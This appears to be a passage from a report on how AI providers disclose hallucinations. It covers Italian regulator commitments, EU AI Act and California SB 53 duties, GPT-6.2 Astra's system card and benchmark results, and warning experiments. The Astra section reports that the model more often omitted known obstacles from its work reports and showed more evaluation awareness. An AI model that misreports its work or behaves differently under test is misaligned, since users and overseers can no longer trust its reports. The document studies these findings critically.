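ScaleUp had to explain what NOVA AI does as well as warn users about hallucinations. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026), the press release that announced all three outcomes, describes the app as a single interface to several chatbots that does not aggregate or process their responses. The company also agreed to show what each subscription plan includes before customers pay.

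DeepSeek promised two things that the others did not. One was to add an extra line at the end of answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance: "This answer is AI-generated. Check its accuracy." This line is fixed text, whereas Mistral relies on its model to generate such cautions.

DeepSeek's other promise was to reduce hallucinations. DeepSeek's *PS12942* (2025), the filing that contains its commitments, describes three stages:

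- before and during the main training, it filters out low-quality data;
- afterwards, it trains the model on specially written questions and answers, and uses a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, to penalise hallucinations;
- once the model is in use, it lets users turn on web search and gives priority to authoritative sources.

DeepSeek also promised workshops to teach its staff Italian consumer law. It describes several of the technical measures as already done, so it is hard to tell how much of what it promised was new.

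If a company breaks its commitments, AGCM can reopen the case and can fine the company between €10,000 and €10 million. For repeated breaches, it can also suspend the company's business for up to 30 days. The commitments do not set a precedent. When AGCM opened the cases, it argued that using a free chatbot is a commercial decision. PPC Land reports that AGCM "determined" this, but AGCM never had to prove it, and another provider could still contest it.

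### The dispute with the communications regulator

AGCM has to ask AGCOM for an opinion when a commercial practice spreads over the internet. In all three cases, AGCOM refused to give one. In *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), on DeepSeek, AGCOM argued that the chatbot works as a search engine built on generative AI, because it gathers material from across the web and combines it into one answer. That would bring the chatbot under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, which AGCOM supervises in Italy. AGCOM cited a recital in the EU AI Act that gives a chatbot searching the web as an example of how AI can provide an online search engine.

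AGCM replied by comparing DeepSeek's chatbot with Google. Given the greeting "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?"), Google returned results about a Dalida song of that name, while the chatbot answered that it was well and asked how the user was. AGCM also noted that DeepSeek searched the web only if the user pressed a button, and that people use chatbots for tasks unrelated to search, such as writing poems and solving equations. In any case, a search engine under the DSA must first be an intermediary service, and AGCOM had not shown that DeepSeek was an intermediary service.

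The experiment doesn't settle much, since a product can be a search engine for some questions and not for others. The point about the button will also weaken if chatbots start searching without being asked. AGCM's better argument is that the DSA leaves consumer protection law in place. It cited a 2018 ruling of the EU Court of Justice, under which consumer law gives way only where a more specific rule imposes incompatible duties and leaves the company no room for manoeuvre. A duty under the DSA to write clear terms of service is compatible with a duty to put a warning under the chat box.

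AGCM went ahead on its own reading of the law. PPC Land describes the dispute as resolved in AGCM's favour, which is less accurate because AGCOM reserved the right to act under the DSA and called for a new agreement between the two authorities on who does what. The division of responsibilities has practical consequences for companies. Under the DSA, the French regulator would probably be mainly responsible for supervising Mistral, because the company is based in France, whereas AGCM could apply Italian consumer law to it directly.

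### How much the commitments achieved

The clearest improvement is that the warning is now in Italian. An English warning is of little use to users who read only Italian, and nothing DeepSeek told AGCM suggested that translating it would be difficult. The new lines are also easier to find and include an instruction to the user. AGCM thought DeepSeek's version was more effective because it includes the word "always" and mentions inaccuracies.

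AGCM objected to a generic warning but accepted another generic warning in its place. None of the new warnings specifies which questions the chatbot tends to get wrong or how often. "Inaccuracies" is also a mild word for hallucinations, which AGCM had defined to include invented information. A person warned of inaccuracies may expect a date that is off by a year, not an email address that has never existed. "Always check" is also a demanding instruction. Few users will check every answer, and those who did would have little reason to ask a chatbot. The Munich court made a similar point to Google about its AI summaries.

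DeepSeek's extra line is closer to a targeted warning, since it appears only on subjects where mistakes can do serious harm. But its wording is the same for a tax deadline as for a drug dose. The woman who takes lithium would see the same line under a dangerous answer about ibuprofen as someone who takes no other medication would see under a correct one. It would not tell her what to check or suggest that she ask a pharmacist.

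AGCM concluded that the measures would let consumers make an informed choice about "if, when and how" to use DeepSeek. A general warning helps them a little in deciding whether to use a chatbot, but to decide when and how, they need to know where it is weak. AGCM had also argued that users need information about hallucinations to choose between DeepSeek and its competitors, but a warning cannot help them choose if every product carries much the same one. A common measure of errors, like the R-value for insulation, would let them compare products. In effect, AGCM brought three companies up to the industry's usual practice and left that practice as the standard.

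AGCM also did not require the companies to test whether people notice the new warnings or check more answers because of them. There is experimental evidence on this question. AGCM could reasonably reply that Article 7 concerns the information a company gives, and that the authority had no power to set a quality standard for language models. It also said that DeepSeek's warnings were sufficient without the company's promise to reduce hallucinations, which it treated as a welcome extra.

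That promise is nevertheless the part most likely to help users, if DeepSeek keeps it, and the hardest to enforce, because DeepSeek set no target and gave no starting figure. If its chatbot invented a citation in 8 of every 100 answers to Italian legal questions, DeepSeek could filter its data, hold its workshops and report both to AGCM on time without lowering that rate. PPC Land also observes that the company has to show it has taken the measures, but not that errors have fallen. AGCM can verify a banner by opening the website, but it has no comparable way to verify a drop in errors.

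As a modest alternative, AGCM could have had DeepSeek run a fixed set of Italian questions before and after the changes and submit both results. This would have let DeepSeek count hallucinations even if nobody can eliminate them. DeepSeek would also have had to report refusals, because it could lower its error rate by refusing more questions.

Users may not learn much from the companies' reports either. AGCM's decisions require DeepSeek and Mistral to inform AGCM that they have carried out their commitments, but not to publish anything. AGCM said in its press release of 30 April 2026 that the permanent notices had been added. By then DeepSeek's report was probably due, but Mistral and ScaleUp still had weeks or months to submit theirs.

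## The EU AI Act: different information for users, businesses and regulators

Like AGCM's decisions, the EU's 2024 AI Act gives regulators information that the public does not get. Providers must tell chatbot users that they are dealing with an AI. Companies that build products on another developer's model can learn much more, as can regulators.

Suppose a developer tests its model on legal questions with web search turned off, and finds that 6% of the court cases the model cites do not exist. A tenant is using the developer's own chatbot to prepare for an eviction hearing. One software company wants to use the same model to build a research tool for law firms, and another wants to sell such a tool to courts. All three have good reason to want to know about the 6%, but the Act treats them very differently.

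### What the tenant learns

Under Article 50 of the amended EU AI Act, providers must design chatbots so that people know, by their first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI system. This duty doesn't apply if that would be obvious to someone like the average consumer in EU consumer law.

In its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the European Commission interprets the exception narrowly. A coding assistant that only professional developers can use may qualify, but a chatbot open to the general public does not if its audience includes children or others who may not recognise an AI. The tenant will therefore see a notice even if she has used chatbots for years.

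One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. The Commission does not accept a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions, or a vague reference to an "assistant". It expects periodic reminders where users are more likely to be misled, such as in legal, health or financial advice, or where they may become attached to the chatbot. It also wants providers to avoid "banner blindness", where users ignore notices that appear too often.

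These are sensible rules for getting users to notice a message, but the European Commission limits this message to the fact that the user is talking to something artificial and non-human. A legal chatbot might have to remind the tenant several times that it is an AI, but the duty would not require it to mention that it invents cases. The guidelines also cover AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings. Agents must identify themselves and the person they are acting for, and must identify themselves again to that person at key steps such as reporting back. The duty does not require them to disclose that they failed to do the task.

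According to the Commission, the notice should help people avoid overreliance and adjust their trust in what they read. It may help a caller who would otherwise have mistaken a synthetic voice for a clerk. The tenant already knows that she is using an AI. She needs a different notice, warning her that a case with a plausible name, court and date may not exist.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they will guide the authorities that enforce Article 50, so a provider that discloses only that its chatbot is an AI faces little risk of enforcement under that article.

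### What a court would learn

Article 13 comes much closer to requiring a targeted warning. It applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that depends mainly on what a system is for. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists employment, education and the administration of justice among the high-risk areas. A research tool for judges would probably count as high-risk, but the same tool for law firms probably would not, and neither would a general-purpose chatbot that happens to answer a tenant's legal questions.

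The provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions to its deployers, meaning the organisations and professionals that use the system in their work. The instructions must cover:

- the level of accuracy that the deployer can expect, and the metrics behind it;
- known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy;
- known or foreseeable circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, including when people misuse the system in ways the provider could foresee;
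- where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

A court that bought the research tool should therefore learn that the model invents cases when web search is off. This is roughly what a reasonable person in the court's position would want to know, and it is specific enough to act on, since the court could keep search on or have a clerk look up every case.

Much still depends on which metric the provider chooses. Suppose the tool reaches the right legal conclusion in 190 of 200 test questions, but 12 of those 190 answers cite a case that does not exist. "95% accurate" would be true but would not reveal the invented cases. The provider would have to disclose them as a known circumstance that creates a risk, and it might argue that a false citation does not endanger anyone's rights if the conclusion is correct.

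Even if the instructions include a good metric, Article 13 requires the provider to give them to the court but not to the litigants, who may have the most to lose if a judge relies on a precedent that does not exist.

### What other businesses and regulators learn

*Article 53* applies to developers of general-purpose models, which other companies can build into many products. Developers must keep technical documentation and provide it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They must also give businesses that intend to build on a model enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of it.

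That should help the company making a tool for law firms, but the minimum list of information for such businesses, in Annex XII of the Act, does not include accuracy. It covers the model's intended tasks, size, architecture, accepted formats and licence, and some information about its training data. A developer could complete the list without mentioning invented cases. The developer would not necessarily have complied, because Article 53 also requires it to give these businesses a good understanding of the model's limitations. It is hard to see how a business making a legal research tool could have that understanding without knowing that the model makes up precedents.

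Developers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a *Model Documentation Form* that indicates which items are for the AI Office, national authorities or businesses building on the model.

| Item in the form | AI Office and national authorities | Businesses building on the model |
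|---|---|---|
| Intended or restricted uses | Yes, on request | Yes |
| General description of the architecture | Yes, on request | Yes |
| How the developer filtered and processed its data | Yes, on request | Yes |
| What the developer designed the model to optimise for in training | Yes, on request | No |
| Methods for detecting bias in the training data | Yes, on request | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes, on request | No |

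The form has no field for accuracy or known errors, although it has one for the energy used in training, which developers report to two significant figures. The row on what the developer optimised for is relevant to sycophancy, because the form's example describes training on human preferences. A company building a companion chatbot would not automatically receive that row, although it might well want to know whether training had rewarded agreement.

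Developers that have signed the code promise to give businesses any additional information they need to understand the model's limitations for their own products, normally within 14 days. The company building the legal tool could ask how often the model invents cases and would have a strong claim to an answer, while a company building a recipe app would have a weaker one. Developers may still protect trade secrets, but an error rate on legal questions reveals little about how they built the model.

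This puts the business in much the same position as patients under the old English rule, who were entitled to a truthful answer if they knew what to ask. A legal software company probably knows what to ask. The tenant uses the same model and may rely on its answer in court the next morning, but Article 53 gives her no right to ask because she isn't building a product with the model.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties if they publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use. A business building on such a model may have to do its own testing. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones and could affect the public on a large scale if they fail.

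For models with systemic risk, *Annex XI* requires developers to describe their evaluations in detail, including the results and the method for identifying limitations. If the developer of the tenant's chatbot has such a model and has measured how often it invents cases, the AI Office should be able to get that measurement. The requirement is less clear for other developers, because Article 53 mentions evaluation results for all of them but the annex lists such results only for models with systemic risk.

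Under the code, the AI Office must state the purpose of each request and ask only for what is strictly necessary for its work. This protects developers from speculative requests, but officials need some idea of a problem before they can ask about it. Neither annex expressly requires a test for invented citations, so a developer that has never run one may have no results to hand over.

The public gets much less information. Developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, and signatories must publish contact details so that regulators and businesses can request the documentation. Oliver and Bommasani encourage developers to consider publishing the rest, but the code does not require it. The tenant could learn something about the model's training data, but this would hardly help them judge whether a particular case exists.

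### Which duties apply in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Article 13, which would require the most disclosure about the invented cases, will apply to systems in the listed areas, including the research tool for courts, from 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028.

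White & Case explain that the delay gives businesses time to prepare while technical standards and guidelines are still being developed. This is a reasonable argument for delaying the disclosure of accuracy figures, which are hard to compare without a common test, as the FTC found with home insulation. It is a weaker argument for letting providers wait to tell deployers about the circumstances in which they already know their systems fail.

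The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The Commission approved the content of its guidelines only two weeks before the duty took effect and put off formal adoption until translations were ready. By 5 November it had posted the guidelines in other EU languages.

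Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025. Hill (2025) explains in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the AI Office could enforce it for new models from August 2026 but must wait until August 2027 for models already on the market. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the amendments also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider built the underlying model. One regulator can therefore examine both the tenant's chatbot and the documentation for its underlying model.

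### California's public reports

California requires more public disclosure than the EU, but on a much narrower subject. Its SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, those that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report that gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can include all of this in a system card.

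A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. If a chatbot overlooked the same drug interaction in 60 separate conversations and seriously harmed 60 people, the developer would not have to report that risk, because the harm did not come from a single incident and the failure is not one of the listed kinds. Invented court cases are even further from the definition.

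The tenant can therefore read a report on whether the model might help someone build a biological weapon, but the developer does not have to say in it that the model makes up court cases. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but ordinary consumer law would cover a false claim that the model never makes up citations. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than an earlier bill the governor had vetoed.

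SB 53 does handle secrets better than the EU code. Developers can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from a published report, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Under the EU code, the documentation remains confidential unless the developer chooses to publish it. California also keeps some information from the public, including developers' risk assessments of models they use internally, which go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

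### Should experts or users know?

The best reason to inform businesses and regulators first is that they can do more with the information. Suppose the tool for law firms produces 10,000 citations a month, of which 600 are invented. If the company checks each citation against a database of real cases and catches 95% of the fakes, 30 reach the lawyers. If it displays a warning instead, and lawyers who heed it catch a fifth of the fakes, 480 go unnoticed. The database check also protects people who never read warnings, including the judge who receives the lawyers' filings.

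An error rate also takes some skill to interpret. The 6% applies to one set of questions with search turned off, so a tenant with search turned on could easily misinterpret it. Developers may be more candid in a confidential document than in a published one, which competitors can quote and the FTC can compare with the developer's advertising. The European Commission's concern about banner blindness is another reason to keep notices short, since each added fact makes people less likely to read any of the notice.

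But users bear the harm. If the tenant cites an invented case, she may lose her home, while the developer risks one subscription at most. A business customer may have more reason to fix the problem, because law firms will stop paying for a tool that embarrasses them in court. But the tenant is using the developer's own chatbot, so no business customer is involved. She depends on the developer to correct the fault voluntarily, or on the AI Office to ask about the fault and act on the answer.

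A user also doesn't need an expert's understanding to protect herself. A warning such as "This chatbot sometimes invents court cases, so look up each one before you use it" tells her what to do without statistics. The D.C. Circuit made a similar distinction in *Canterbury* between a doctor's expertise and a patient's choice.

The argument from expertise supports giving businesses and regulators more detail, but it is a weak reason to keep the main finding from everyone else. Once a developer has written up its invented cases for the AI Office, publishing a short version would take little extra work. Journalists and researchers could read it even if most users did not. The more serious objection is again that developers might test less unless the law also required testing.

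For now, users would have to rely on the ban on misleading omissions, which AGCM used in Italy, to get this information. The European Commission notes that Article 50 leaves that ban in place, so a national authority could argue that a tendency to invent court cases is one of the main characteristics of a chatbot sold for legal help.

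## GPT-6.2 Astra: from the system card to the chat window

Neither the EU nor California requires developers to tell the public how often their chatbots invent facts, but some of this information becomes public anyway. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, information about two of its limitations was available the same day. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that when the model did not have the right answer to a factual question, it guessed 59% of the time. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that in two tests the model had more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file.

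Rojas (2026) writes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users can choose Astra in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI intends Astra for demanding professional work and offers a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, for everyday use. The typical Astra user is therefore a subscriber using it for work. Both limitations could easily change what that person does with the result, which is roughly the criterion in legal tests of materiality.

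### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to publish a short document with each model, explaining what the model was for, how they had tested it and how well it worked for different groups of people. One of their sample cards described a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card broke down the program's errors by age and sex, and showed that it was especially likely to detect a smile on an older man who was not smiling. Someone planning to use the program on photographs from a care home would have known from the card to expect such errors.

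Model cards only work if developers fill them in. Only 17.4% of those on Hugging Face covered limitations, but that figure dates from 2024 and includes the work of hobbyists as well as companies, so it isn't evidence of what OpenAI or Google publish today.

A chatbot is harder to describe than a smile detector, because its answers also depend on the instructions, filters and search tools the provider has built around the model. Developers began to document the whole system, and OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in 2023. The purpose of the documentation also changed. Mitchell and her colleagues wrote for people deciding whether a model suited their needs. OpenAI described its card for GPT-5.6, a model from July 2026, as "a detailed report of the work we did to understand and mitigate" safety risks before release. In such a card, the company mainly explains why it thought the model was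 safe to release.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the direct predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, lists seven "most important things to know" about the launch, including the model's ability to find security flaws, its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its rules) and how well people can monitor its reasoning. None of the seven concerns made-up facts. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapter on hallucinations starts on page 19 and takes up about a page, while the chapter on monitoring runs to more than 25 pages. This use of space is defensible if the main worry is that the model might break into a hospital's computers, but it gives an accountant little help in deciding whether to trust the model on tax law.

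The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores large AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the fall may come from changes in the questions and the companies covered. The index also counts information published anywhere, so a company could score well with documents that its users never open.

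### What the 59% measures

The figure comes from a test of factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* describes an earlier version, for which a language model generated 6,000 questions in six domains from academic and industry sources. The model being tested can use only what it learned in training, and it may decline to answer.

Artificial Analysis (2025) designed its index's scoring to counter the incentive to guess that OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes. The index adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores refusals.

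The hallucination rate is a separate figure with an unusual denominator, the questions that the model did not get right. It is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly instead of admitting that it did not know. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra gets 60 of 100 questions right. Of the other 40, it answers about 24 wrongly (59%) and admits not knowing about 16. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of only 4% when the firm tested it in October. In the table, the rates of 59% and 4% are real, but the numbers of right answers are assumptions to illustrate the arithmetic.

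| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Admits not knowing | Wrong answers as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, if it gets 60 right | 60 | 24 | 16 | 24 of 84, or 29% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, if it gets 60 right | 60 | 2 | 38 | 2 of 62, or 3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, if it gets 50 right | 50 | 2 | 48 | 2 of 52, or 4% |

On these assumptions, 29% of the answers the model gives are false, though a user who read "59% hallucination rate" would probably think most of them are. The test questions are also hard. Artificial Analysis reported in November 2025 that all but three of the models it had tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly on difficult questions. Someone who asks ordinary questions with web search on should see far fewer errors.

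The difference between the two models is still large. If Argon gets 50 right, Astra gives ten more right answers and 22 more wrong ones. Argon is therefore the better choice whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The harm is usually smaller than that in a pub quiz, but it is certainly greater for the lithium patient asking about ibuprofen, who would be much better off with a chatbot that answered "I don't know".

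This is barely visible in the firm's overall ranking, where GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the ranking in October, it gave avoiding hallucination 5% of the weight and factual accuracy 10%. Argon scored 50 in that revision, against 58 for the leader, so its tendency to admit ignorance did not make it the best model overall.

极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, puts the average cost of a task in the ranking at $4 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $26.54 for Claude Fable 5.2. A business might sensibly choose the cheaper model and spend some of the savings on checking its output, but only if it knows that there is more to check. The article also reports that developers who tried the model at launch complained of more hallucinations, among other things, and notes that some important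 qualifications to OpenAI's test scores appeared in footnotes in very small type.

### Obstacles that the model leaves out

The other limitation concerns work rather than facts. Suppose an accounts assistant asks GPT-6.2 Astra to total a year's supplier invoices from twelve monthly files, and the file for March will not open. A good reply gives the total for eleven months and says that March is missing, while a bad one presents the same total as the figure for the year. She could check every invoice behind that figure and find no mistake, because the model left out only the fact that March was missing. A lawyer would call this a half-truth if a person did it.

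*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, lists the card's seven opening highlights. According to the third, both new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests (which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends) but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The word "known" matters because it means the model had run into the problem and still did not report it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page called "Blocker Deception" (a blocker is anything that stops a task), a considerably harsher name than the description in the highlights.

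OpenAI had already been testing for similar failures. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), its October system card, lists "Blocker Deception" and "Broken Search Tool" as tests and has a heading on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. The company therefore deserves some credit for deliberately measuring this limitation, finding that it had got worse and reporting it near the top of the Astra card.

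OpenAI also says that instructions it added to Codex substantially reduce the omissions. This probably helps Codex users more than any warning would, because it makes the model itself more likely to report the problem. Other companies that buy access to the model from OpenAI would presumably have to write similar instructions for their own products, and they can do so only if they know about the problem. The system card may therefore do more good by informing these companies than by informing users directly.

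The tests may understate how often this happens in real work. The card's highlights also report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, meaning it more often seemed to recognise a test. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. A model that recognises a test might report obstacles more reliably there than it does for the accounts assistant. Recognising the test might also make no difference, and OpenAI's finding does not show which is the case.

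OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra system card six days after publishing it, expanding on the limits of its alignment tests. According to the change log, the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. This is an important qualification to the mostly favourable results, and anyone who read only the original card would have missed it.

### What a subscriber would see

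The accounts assistant is unlikely to have read any of this. The table shows where she might come across each limitation. OpenAI may have since changed any wording the table gives from 2025.

| Place | Guessing at facts | Leaving out obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| System card | About a page on hallucinations in the card for GPT-6 Astra; nothing on them in the seven highlights for GPT-6.2 | One of the seven highlights, and a page called "Blocker Deception" |
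| Launch post | For GPT-6 Astra, a hallucination rate from OpenAI | Reported for GPT-6.2; the section on safety and alignment is sixth of seven |
| Help pages and terms of use | In 2025, a help page that mentioned made-up quotes and citations, and a term against treating answers as the sole source of truth | The same general advice |
| Chat window | In 2025, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." | The same line |
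| The reply | An admission of not knowing, in about 41% of the cases where the model lacks the right answer | A mention of the obstacle, less often than with GPT-6 Astra |

Both limitations are failures to disclose something in the reply. The hallucination rate measures how often the reply doesn't disclose that the model lacks an answer, and OpenAI's tests measure how often it doesn't disclose that the model could not do part of a task. A notice elsewhere in the product is meant to make up for these omissions, so it should at least mention them.

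The notice that Frederick Riehl saw under ChatGPT's text box in 2023 mentioned "people, places, or facts". By 2025 OpenAI had replaced it with the shorter one in the table, which is better in that it tells users to check, but no longer indicates what kind of errors to expect. Anthropic's notice for Claude ("Claude can make mistakes. Please double-check responses.") and Google's for Gemini ("Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it.") didn't indicate this either.

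Zhou and colleagues still describe brief warnings such as "AI can make mistakes" as common practice in 2026. Such a warning is equally true of a model that guesses 59% of the time and one that guesses 4%. It also poorly describes the missing March file, because "check important info" suggests looking for wrong numbers in the reply, while the assistant needs to look for something that is missing.

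Software designers have asked for more than this for years. Microsoft's *Make clear how well a system can do what it can do*, the second of its guidelines for AI products, gives the example of Hugging Chat, a chatbot that in February 2024 displayed the notice "Generated content may be inaccurate or false". The notice falls short of the guideline, because users learn from it that the system may fail, but not how often or at what. Microsoft adds the useful caution that measures against overreliance can backfire, so companies should test them with their actual users.

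### Whether to show users the rates

Users could learn from these figures that one model nearly always admits when it doesn't know and another does so less than half the time. Most already believe that chatbots make mistakes, but they can't detect this difference by reading ten fluent answers.

Publishing the rate next to the model's name, where subscribers choose a model, would also give developers a commercial reason to train models to admit ignorance more often instead of guessing. Argon's result suggests that a low rate is achievable, though perhaps with fewer right answers.

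One objection is that error rates vary by task. Artificial Analysis itself advises people to choose a model for their particular use, because models that do well overall can do worse in some fields. The 59% applies to hard questions with the model at its maximum effort setting. A figure under the chat box would be wrong for a cook asking about cooking times, and probably for a lawyer with search turned on.

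I would not call that a reason to publish nothing.

The objection rules out a single figure for all subjects, but a provider could give separate figures for a few subjects, such as law and medicine. OpenAI can also test its models on something close to real use. According to its *Safety overview*, it compared GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. The hallucination results in the GPT-6 Astra card cover conversations that users had flagged, which are more realistic than quiz questions but probably contain more errors than ordinary conversations.

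The figures also change quickly. The lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis had measured fell from 17% in spring 2026 to 1% by September. In October the firm removed some questions, added others and corrected ambiguous ones, so earlier and later scores are not comparable. GPT-6.2 Astra came out only 75 days after GPT-6 Astra.

A company's own figures can change even faster. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. The first copies, from the afternoon of the release, gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2%. A copy made about two hours after the last of these gave 2%, and the rate for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had fallen from 12.2% to 9.4%. The changes made the new model appear to hallucinate about a fifth as often as the old one, rather than about a third. OpenAI told Fortune that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best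 estimate and allow users to make meaningful comparisons, but it kept changing the rate after that.

Frequent change is a good reason to date each figure and explain how the company calculated it. It is a weaker reason to leave figures out of the product, because a provider can update a line in a chat window far more easily than a drug company can reprint a leaflet. OpenAI also concedes in its explanation that people use these numbers to compare models.

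The risk of misreading is harder to deal with. OpenAI's 2% for GPT-6 Astra and Artificial Analysis' 59% for its successor are both called hallucination rates, but they come from different tests, so they don't show that the newer model is 30 times worse. A low rate can also mislead. The 1% in September belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that answered 5 of 100 questions correctly, got one wrong and declined the other 94 would have a rate of about 1% and be nearly useless. A hallucination rate therefore needs to appear with the share of questions that the model gets right.

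Relative figures are also hard to interpret without a baseline. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, repeats a report by the news site The New Stack that OpenAI's tests found the model twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen points out that the headline does not explain what Astra is being compared with. The starting rate also matters. If the rate rose from 1% to 2%, a programmer who hands over 100 tasks would get one more hidden failure, but if it rose from 20% to 40%, they would get 20 more. Owen's advice, to run the tests oneself and read the changes before accepting them, is sound in either case.

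That headline also shows what a company risks by being candid. OpenAI tested for a failure and published the one it found, while a competitor that never ran the test had nothing to report. Outside testers such as Artificial Analysis can reduce the problem for factual questions, because they put the same questions to every developer's model. They would have more trouble measuring how often a finished product fails to mention obstacles, because its behavior depends heavily on instructions that the provider can change at any time.

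In the chat window, a plain sentence would probably serve most people better than a percentage. "When this model does not know a fact, it often guesses" is accurate for GPT-6.2 Astra and would be false for Gemini 4 Argon, so users would learn something specific to the product they are using. The sentence would stay accurate if the guessing rate changed slightly, and it could link to dated figures by subject.

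ChatGPT Work may not need a statistic to alert users to obstacles that the model omits. When GPT-6.2 Astra tries to open the March file, ordinary software handles the request and can record that it failed. ChatGPT Work could show the accounts assistant a list of such failures beside the finished total, whether or not the model mentions them. She would see from the list that March is missing, though the list would not include every obstacle, since a model can also give up on a step without any file or tool failing.

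## Experiments on whether warnings change reliance

A warning such as "When this model does not know a fact, it often guesses" helps users only if it changes what they do with the answers. Researchers test warnings by giving people advice from an AI, some of it deliberately wrong, and comparing those who saw a warning with those who did not. Generic warnings have mostly done poorly in these experiments. Warnings that identify a particular weakness have done better, but fewer researchers have tested them.

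### Measuring reliance

To judge a warning, researchers need to know what share of correct AI advice people accept and what share of incorrect advice they accept. A warning clearly helps if people accept less incorrect advice and just as much correct advice. If they accept less of both, whether the warning helps depends on how often the AI is right and how well people do without it.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 85 right. Its user would get half of the questions right on her own. She accepts 80% of the chatbot's answers, right and wrong alike, so she gets 68 right answers from it. She works out the other 20 questions herself and gets 10 right, for a total of 78.

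| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right answers taken from the chatbot | Right answers of her own | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80% | 80% | 68 | 10 | 78 |
| Generic warning | 70% | 70% | 59.5 | 15 | 74.5 |
| Targeted warning | 80% | 50% | 68 | 12.25 | 80.25 |

With the generic warning, she accepts 10.5 wrong answers instead of 12, so the warning would seem to succeed in a study that measured only reliance on wrong advice. But she also rejects 8.5 right answers and ends up worse off. The targeted warning leaves her with about 80 right answers because she becomes suspicious only where the chatbot is wrong.

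The same calculation works for other numbers. If the chatbot is right in a share *p* of cases and the user alone in a share *u*, and she accepts a share *r* of right advice and *w* of wrong advice, then:

score = *p* × *r* + *u* × [*p* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*)]

In the example, the chatbot is right 85% of the time, so the harm from a one-percentage-point drop in her acceptance of right advice is nearly six times (85/15) the benefit of the same drop for wrong advice. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time, the harm would be 19 times the benefit. As chatbots improve, warnings therefore need to target wrong advice more precisely, or they will do more harm than good.

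This assumes that a user who rejects an answer has only her own judgment to fall back on. If she took every rejected answer to a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time, the generic warning would raise her total from 87 to 88. The fireworks company also had another source to check, since it could have looked up the address on the Commission's website. The example also counts all mistakes equally, but the woman who takes lithium might sensibly give up many right answers to avoid one overdose.

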